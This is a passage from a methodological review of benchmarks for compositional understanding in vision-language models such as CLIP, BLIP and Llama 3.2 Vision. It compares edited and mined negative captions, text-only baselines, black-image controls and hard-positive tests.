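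A score well below 50% is also a warning, since a trained classifier can learn to pick whichever sentence BERT doesn't. Mined captions could easily produce such a score. BERT tended to pick the less specific sentences in this study, so if a miner keeps returning generic captions, BERT will tend to pick the false one.

A text-only score gives a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose the baseline knows the answer to a share w of the items from their wording and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy on a balanced test is then

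T = w + (1 − w)/2, so w = 2T − 1.

If a text-only classifier scores 60% on a mined set, about a fifth of the items can be answered from the wording alone. A model that scores 62% on that set may not be using the photographs. A model that scores 85% must be using them, and it gets at least 81% of the other items right, since (0.85 − 0.2)/0.8 ≈ 0.81. This assumes the baseline has found all the clues in the wording. It is also useful to score the model separately on the items the baseline got wrong, because a model that relies on the same clues will do badly there.

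*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* tests Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter multimodal language model from Meta, on SNLI-VE, a dataset that replaces SNLI's premises with photographs. The model had to classify the relabelled test pairs as entailment, neutral or contradiction, using two prompts that listed the three labels in different orders. The paper then repeats the test with randomly cropped photographs and with plain black images in place of the photographs.

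| Image shown | Accuracy, prompt 1 | Accuracy, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the photograph | 44.5% | 41.3% |
| a random crop of it | 34.4% | 38.0% |
| a black image | 36.0% | 36.9% |

With a black image, the model answered "entailment" 84% of the time on one prompt and 90% on the other. Always answering "entailment" would score 35.4% on these pairs, and always answering "contradiction" would score 38.8%. The black-image scores are therefore about what one would expect from a model that almost always answers "entailment".

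Given only a black image, the model still wrote explanations that described a scene. For the hypothesis "the man is inside washing dishes", it described a person standing at a sink, and for "2 basketball players", two people in basketball jerseys. The explanations scored about 0.87 on an automatic measure of similarity to human ones, both with the photographs and without them, so a plausible explanation is no evidence that the model used the picture.

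The researchers conclude that the model makes only limited use of the photographs, since its accuracy fell by just 4 to 9 points when they were replaced with black images. But its accuracy was already low with the photographs. Fine-tuning raised it to 83.3%. The study did not repeat the black-image test on the fine-tuned model, where it would matter most. Crowd workers wrote SNLI's false hypotheses on request, and fine-tuning could teach a model the patterns in their wording. A classifier trained on the hypotheses alone would measure this, while testing an untuned model with black images mostly measures its tendency to answer yes.

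The paper also cites CLOSE, the classifier Gu and colleagues trained on sentence pairs, as a hint that the task may not need images. That is a misreading, because CLOSE received the photograph's vector at test time. An unrelated photograph, the control Li and colleagues used in their tests of left and right, would be better than a black image, which is unlike anything the model normally handles.

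### Captions without sentence structure

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*, asked whether a model needs word order to do well on COCO. They shuffled the words of every caption in the standard COCO and Flickr30k search tests. In separate runs, they cut every photograph into four rows, four columns or nine patches and shuffled those. They tested four models, including CLIP, FLAVA and BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. Most of the models lost only a little accuracy, however the captions or images were shuffled.

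This makes sense because the wrong captions in these searches belong to other test photographs, and most of them mention different things. The scrambled caption "Table a cutting woman cake a is at a" is still enough to identify the cake photograph among photographs of giraffes and baseball players. A binary task with random negatives has the same weakness.

Mined negatives only partly test whether a model uses word order. A model needs word order only when the true and false captions contain the same words, and mined captions seldom do. A model that ignores order can still tell "A woman is cutting a cake at a table" from "A woman is serving slices of cake at a table" by detecting cutting in the image. It has to understand verbs, so a list of objects isn't enough, but it doesn't have to work out who is doing what to whom.

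To test order directly, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark of more than 50,000 items. In its COCO-Order part, a model must pick the original caption from a list that also contains four reordered versions, so chance is 20%. BLIP scored close to chance and FLAVA scored below it. In another part, the false caption swaps the properties of two objects, so that "the crouched cat and the open door" becomes "the open cat and the crouched door". BLIP got 88% of these right and CLIP 62%. When the false caption swapped a verb's subject and object, BLIP got 56% and CLIP 61%.

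Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A model that can't choose between a sentence and its scrambled version is ignoring word order, but one that can may only have recognised which is good English, as a text-only model could. Many of the reversed relations, such as "the grass is eating the horse", can also be rejected without the image. BLIP still gave that sentence a probability of 81% for a photograph of a horse eating grass, so it wasn't even using the clue in the wording.

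Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed a remedy, NegCLIP, which later papers use as a point of comparison. They made it by fine-tuning CLIP on batches that included similar photographs and captions with their words reordered.

Scrambling captions also affects the alignment between models that were never trained to match images with text. He, Trott and Khosla (*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, 2025) compared DINOv2 with several language models on 1,000 COCO photographs. They fitted a regression to predict one model's vectors from the other's, and scored alignment as the average correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out items. They then gave the language models only each caption's nouns, only its nouns and verbs, or all its words in random order.

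The table gives t-values for the drop in alignment across eight pairs of models. A t-value is the average drop divided by its standard error, so it measures how consistent the drop is across pairs more than how large it is. Every drop in the table is statistically significant.

| What the language model received | Predicting text vectors from image vectors, main models | The same, three other language-model families | Predicting image vectors from text vectors, three other families |
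|---|---|---|---|
| nouns | 3.6 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| nouns and verbs | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| all words, scrambled | 22.8 | 9.8 | 8.9 |

For the main models, changing the captions did not reduce how well text vectors predicted image vectors. When image vectors were used to predict text vectors, He and colleagues describe the drops as moderate and similar for captions reduced to nouns or to nouns and verbs, and largest for scrambled captions. They take this as evidence that the shared code is semantic.

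The ranking may also have a less favorable explanation. A scrambled caption contains every noun and verb of the original, so if alignment depended on those words alone, it should do at least as well as the bare nouns. It did worse, perhaps because language models learn from sentences and a jumble of words disturbs their vectors. Both explanations probably hold to some extent, and the experiment can't separate them.

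Altering the photographs gave clearer results. Rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably lower alignment. Blanking out the background lowered it, and keeping only the background lowered it further. The background therefore contributes something that the objects alone don't. He and colleagues also found that alignment rose when they averaged the vectors of several captions of the same photograph, and levelled off at about ten captions. Each caption seems to describe only part of the image.

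### Describing the scene instead of the objects

COCO captions mostly name things, so a natural variation is to describe the same photograph at a higher level. For *What Vision-Language Models 'See' when they See Scenes* (2021), Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt asked crowd workers where each of 1,000 COCO pictures was taken. For a photograph that COCO describes as a baseball player getting ready to swing, one answer was "the picture is shot in a baseball field". They called the collection HL1K and tested whether three models could tell true descriptions from random ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing gives 50.

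| Captions | CLIP | LXMERT | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, naming objects | 99.1 | 79.3 | 64.4 |
| HL1K, naming the scene | 91.5 | 45.5 | 55.3 |
| spoken descriptions of COCO photographs | 98.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

LXMERT and VisualBERT had been trained on COCO captions, so a change of style may account for part of their drop in performance. LXMERT also did much worse on the spoken descriptions, which do name objects. CLIP did well on everything, but its error rate on scene descriptions was about nine times as high as on COCO captions (8.5% against 0.9%).

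Some of CLIP's extra errors may come from wrong labels. Everyday photographs show a limited range of places, so a random scene description is much more likely to be true of an image than a random COCO caption. If two pictures in the set show a beach, "the picture is taken at the beach" fits both. Random negatives are therefore more likely to be mislabeled when captions are more general.

Cafagna and colleagues also tested how CLIP recognises scenes by masking up to three of the objects most typical of the scene in each photograph, such as skateboards and benches for parks. CLIP's probability for the scene description fell steadily as they masked more objects, so CLIP apparently infers the scene from these objects. A high score on scene-level captions is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than a list of objects, at least when the wrong captions are chosen at random.

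In a second experiment, CLIP chose the COCO caption over the scene description 95.7% of the time when nothing was hidden and 71.2% of the time when the objects were hidden. On another collection with different captions, hiding the objects instead made CLIP choose the object description more often. Both descriptions are true, so neither choice is a mistake.

Bexte and colleagues instead asked for a separate yes or no on each description. Their benchmark pairs COCO captions with the HL Dataset's descriptions of the scene, the action or the likely reason for it, and includes only descriptions that people had rated plausible. A model passes an item if it accepts both sentences. ALBEF passed 40% of these items and BLIP 76%. When one caption was true and the other random, so that the model had to accept one and reject the other, ALBEF passed 95% and BLIP 96%. The test with random negatives barely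 separated the two models, although ALBEF rejects many more true descriptions. A system that always says yes would pass every item with two true captions, so scores on those items are meaningful only alongside results on false captions.

### One changed detail

FOIL-COCO (2017) replaces one noun in a COCO caption with the word for a similar object, so that "dog" becomes "cat". *Probing Image–Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) used it to test a model that reads image and text together. A version trained on three million web captions accepted 99.0% of the true captions but rejected only 11.8% of the false ones. A version trained on COCO captions accepted 95.0% and rejected 49.0%.

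Web captions don't always fit their images, and Hendricks and Nematzadeh suggest that the model learned from them to accept any sentence roughly related to the picture. The best system trained on FOIL-COCO accepted 86.7% of the true captions and rejected 89.0% of the false ones, so the task was solvable. But swapping nouns tests only whether a system recognizes objects. A system that can list the objects in the photograph can reject the caption with the cat without representing actions or relations.

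SVO-Probes extends the idea to verbs and subjects, and changes the picture instead of the sentence. Hendricks and Nematzadeh searched the web for photographs matching triplets such as *girl, lie, grass* and *girl, sit, grass*, and asked people to confirm that the sentence about lying fits only one of them. As in COCO-BISON, a system that uses only the text can't tell which image matches.

Benchmarks that edit captions have to deal with wording in another way. SugarCrepe (2023) used more fluent edits than earlier benchmarks, had people filter the results, and removed items that gave text-only models an advantage. The last step balances the set. If a text-only model prefers the true caption in 75 of 100 items, dropping 50 of those 75 leaves a set where it is right half the time. This guards only against clues that the text models used for filtering can detect.

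*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) controls both the caption and the image. Delisle and Perona note that when benchmarks pair two captions with two images, the images usually come from different scenes and about 97% of the pixels differ, so a model might get an item right because of some overall difference between the pictures. In CompoSET, an image generator changes one thing in a scene, such as the colour of a metal tin from red to blue, and leaves the rest alone, so only 8% of the pixels differ on average. Each of the 80 synthetic scenes has about 22 such variants, which change colours, counts, positions, actions or roles. One of the two researchers checked every variant by hand, and they threw out 22% of them.

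Each item pairs both images with both captions, and a model passes only if both correct pairings score higher than both wrong ones. Delisle and Perona tested 22 dual encoders, and none did better than chance. The table also includes a multimodal language model tested on 200 of the items, but its task was somewhat different because it chose between options in a prompt.

| Model | Group score, % |
|---|---|
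| CLIP, smallest version | 4.4 |
| NegCLIP | 7.0 |
| SigLIP2, the best of the 22 | 13.9 |
| chance | 16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 42.5 |

Scores this far below chance don't show that a model prefers the wrong pairing, although Delisle and Perona read them that way for swapped colours, where 21 of the 22 models scored below 6%. A model also fails an item if it scores the same caption higher with both images, which involves no preference for the wrong pairing. A purely additive scorer, which sums an image term and a caption term, always gets zero for this reason. When two images are almost identical, the part of the score that depends on both image and caption hardly changes between them, so a small offset in favour of one caption is enough to make the model fail. The scores do show that these encoders separate the pairs too weakly to be useful.

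Delisle and Perona also conclude that training on edited captions doesn't carry over to edited images, because NegCLIP scores below a version of CLIP that reaches 7.8%. But NegCLIP started from the smallest version, which scores only 4.4%, and improved on it slightly.

CompoSET also varies caption length. A short caption might be "a red metal tin", while a long one describes the whole garden scene and mentions the tin in passing. Most dual encoders lost 2 to 3 points on the long captions. The exception was DreamLIP, which had trained on several detailed descriptions of each image.

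### True rewordings and false additions

All of these tests have one true caption per image, and a model could pass many of them by treating any unusual wording as false. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) adds a second true caption that differs from the original by one small change. For "cutting board next to pan", the false caption replaces "next to" with "far from", and the new true caption replaces it with "near". A model passes if both true captions score higher than the false one. The table gives results for replaced words, in percent. DAC-LLM is a version of CLIP that other researchers fine-tuned on machine-written captions and edited negatives. The last column divides the second by the first.

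| Model | Original caption above the false one | Both true captions above the false one | Share of the first group that also passes the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6 | 46.8 | 76 |
| NegCLIP | 68.6 | 52.1 | 76 |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6 | 48.9 | 56 |
| CLIP trained on edited negatives and reworded positives | 69.0 | 58.0 | 84 |
| random scores | 50.0 | 33.3 | 67 |
| people | 97 | 97 | 100 |

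Random scores lose 16.7 points on the harder test because it has two conditions, so the 14.9-point loss that Kamath and colleagues stress for CLIP is weak evidence of a problem with reworded captions in particular. The result for DAC-LLM is much stronger evidence. It had the best score on the usual test but scored barely above CLIP on the harder one. Even when it had ranked the original caption correctly, it ranked the reworded one correctly less often than random scores would.

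On average, DAC-LLM scored reworded true captions (0.131) about as low as false ones (0.134), and both below the original captions (0.160). During its fine-tuning, small changes to a caption always made it false, so the model could do well by learning to detect changes. Training on reworded true captions as well removed much of the problem, but performance was still far below that of humans.

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested the opposite case, in which lengthening a true description makes it false. They added one plausible but wrong detail, such as "and zebras", to a short correct phrase, such as "a log". The longer phrase is false because it is true only if both parts are. Language models wrote the wrong details, and the researchers checked them against the photographs. The table gives the percentage of items where the model scored the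 short true phrase higher than the longer one, with 50 expected from guessing.

| Model | Qwen's false objects | Qwen's false relations | Mistral's false objects | Mistral's false relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.2 | 27.8 | 34.5 | 21.3 |
| NegCLIP | 62.2 | 45.5 | 54.8 | 33.2 |
| CS-CLIP | 73.6 | 79.2 | 70.2 | 63.4 |

CLIP scored the false description higher most of the time. It did worst on false relations, probably because these tend to mention a second object that is in the picture. In "elephants away from the log", both nouns are correct and only the relation is wrong. Hodosh and Hockenmaier's earlier test with unfinished captions rewarded systems for choosing the longer description, so a system that favors detail would pass that test and fail this one.

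### Learning the truth or learning the test

CS-CLIP, in the last row, is a version of CLIP that Kargi and colleagues fine-tuned by contrasting phrases from captions with edited versions, such as "brown horse" with "white horse". Qwen generated the edits used in training. CS-CLIP's accuracy on false relations falls from 79.2% to 63.4% when another model, Mistral, generates the test, which could mean that CS-CLIP had partly learned Qwen's style.

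The other results make this less likely. CLIP and NegCLIP also do worse on Mistral's relations, by 6.5 and 12.3 points, so Mistral's items are harder. If style were decisive, a version of CS-CLIP trained on Mistral's edits should have done better on Mistral's relations than the version trained on Qwen's, but it scored lower, at 55.0%. CS-CLIP doesn't just prefer short descriptions either. In 58.2% of the Qwen items, it ranked a longer true description first, the short one second and the half-truth last, where guessing would give 17%.

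The gains are also narrow, as models seem to learn the kinds of error they see in training. CS-CLIP improved on CLIP by 42 points on Qwen's half-truths, but by only 5.8 points on average across 16 existing benchmarks of edited captions. Training with whole captions in which only the objects were false left accuracy on relations at 36.5%, and adding false relations raised it to 82.7%.

In *HNC*, Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues (2023) found the same with older models. They trained the matching heads of ViLBERT and VisualBERT on FOIL-COCO and tested them on VALSE, a benchmark with many kinds of edited caption. The two models reached 77% and 79% on VALSE's noun swaps, which resemble the training data, but averaged 51% and 50% on the ten other types, such as counting and relations. After training on 16 million captions that Dönmez and colleagues generated from annotated scenes, the models scored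 66% and 68% on the paper's own human-written test, but only 53% and 54% on VALSE.

Models may transfer poorly in this way because they learned the style of the edits, or because they learned a real but limited skill, such as checking for objects, that doesn't help with counting. Testing them on captions that were reworded with the same kind of edit but remain true separates these causes better. By that test, DAC-LLM had mostly learned to spot edits.

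CLoVe, a dual encoder trained on edited captions, provides similar evidence. Of 14 dual encoders that Delisle and Perona list, it scores highest on SugarCrepe (84.9%) but lowest on SugarCrepe++ (56.1%), a follow-up that gives each photograph two differently worded true captions. The smallest CLIP, which has the same architecture, scores 78.6% and 65.5% respectively.

Hard negatives can also be made without any wording. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou et al., 2026) creates them by mixing the vectors of existing wrong captions or adding a little noise to them. Because these negatives contain no edited text, a model can't learn an editor's habits from them. The paper evaluates the method on image classification and search, so its effect on judging whole sentences remains open.

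### Edited and mined negatives compared

| | Edited negative | Mined negative |
|---|---|---|
| Where the sentence comes from | a person or program changes part of a true caption | a person wrote it about another photograph |
| Difference from the true caption | one known detail | usually several, unknown until someone reads both |
| Clues in the wording | odd or implausible sentences | generic captions that keep coming back |
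| Risk of being true after all | low when the new detail clearly contradicts the photograph | high near the top of the miner's list |
| What a wrong answer reveals | which property the model missed | that the model missed something |

Edited captions are useful for diagnosing a model's errors. If a model accepts "a knife to the right of a cake" for a photograph with the knife on the left, the cause is clear. Edited captions are less useful for measuring how a model will do on ordinary sentences, because the builder decides which errors occur and how often. Mined captions are closer to the sentences people write, and the mistakes models make on them are a fair sample of what a large collection contains. But when a model accepts a mined caption, the cause is less clear, because the model may have missed the verb, the number of people or the colour of a shirt, or the caption may be true.

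Which kind is harder depends on the dataset, and SugarCrepe and SVO-Probes gave opposite results. Edited captions can be extremely similar to the true one. In CompoSET, a general text encoder gave the paired captions an average cosine of 0.85 for short captions and 0.97 for long ones, and few collections contain a natural caption that close to another and still false. But the similarity of two captions is a poor guide to how hard the photographs are to tell apart, because the photographs can still differ visibly, as when a tin is red in one and blue in the other.

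The two kinds of negative contain different clues, so testing a model on one kind can show whether it relied on clues in the other. Learning to spot edits doesn't help with mined captions, which nobody edited, and learning to reject generic captions doesn't help with edits of detailed ones. If fine-tuning on edited captions also raises a model's accuracy on mined captions, the model has probably learned something about photographs.

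The most useful idea in the edited tests was to include reworded true captions, which exposed DAC-LLM's weakness. COCO allows something similar because it has about five true captions for each photograph, each written by a different person. A strict version of the mined task could require the model to score all five above the mined caption. For the cake photograph, every true caption, however sparse, would have to score higher than "A woman is serving slices of cake at a table". Chance is about 17%, since random scores would put the mined caption last of the six one time in six.

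Mislabelled negatives still lower scores in this version. If 30% of the mined captions are true, a perfect judge puts those last only by chance, one time in six, so its score is 0.7 + 0.3/6, or 75%.
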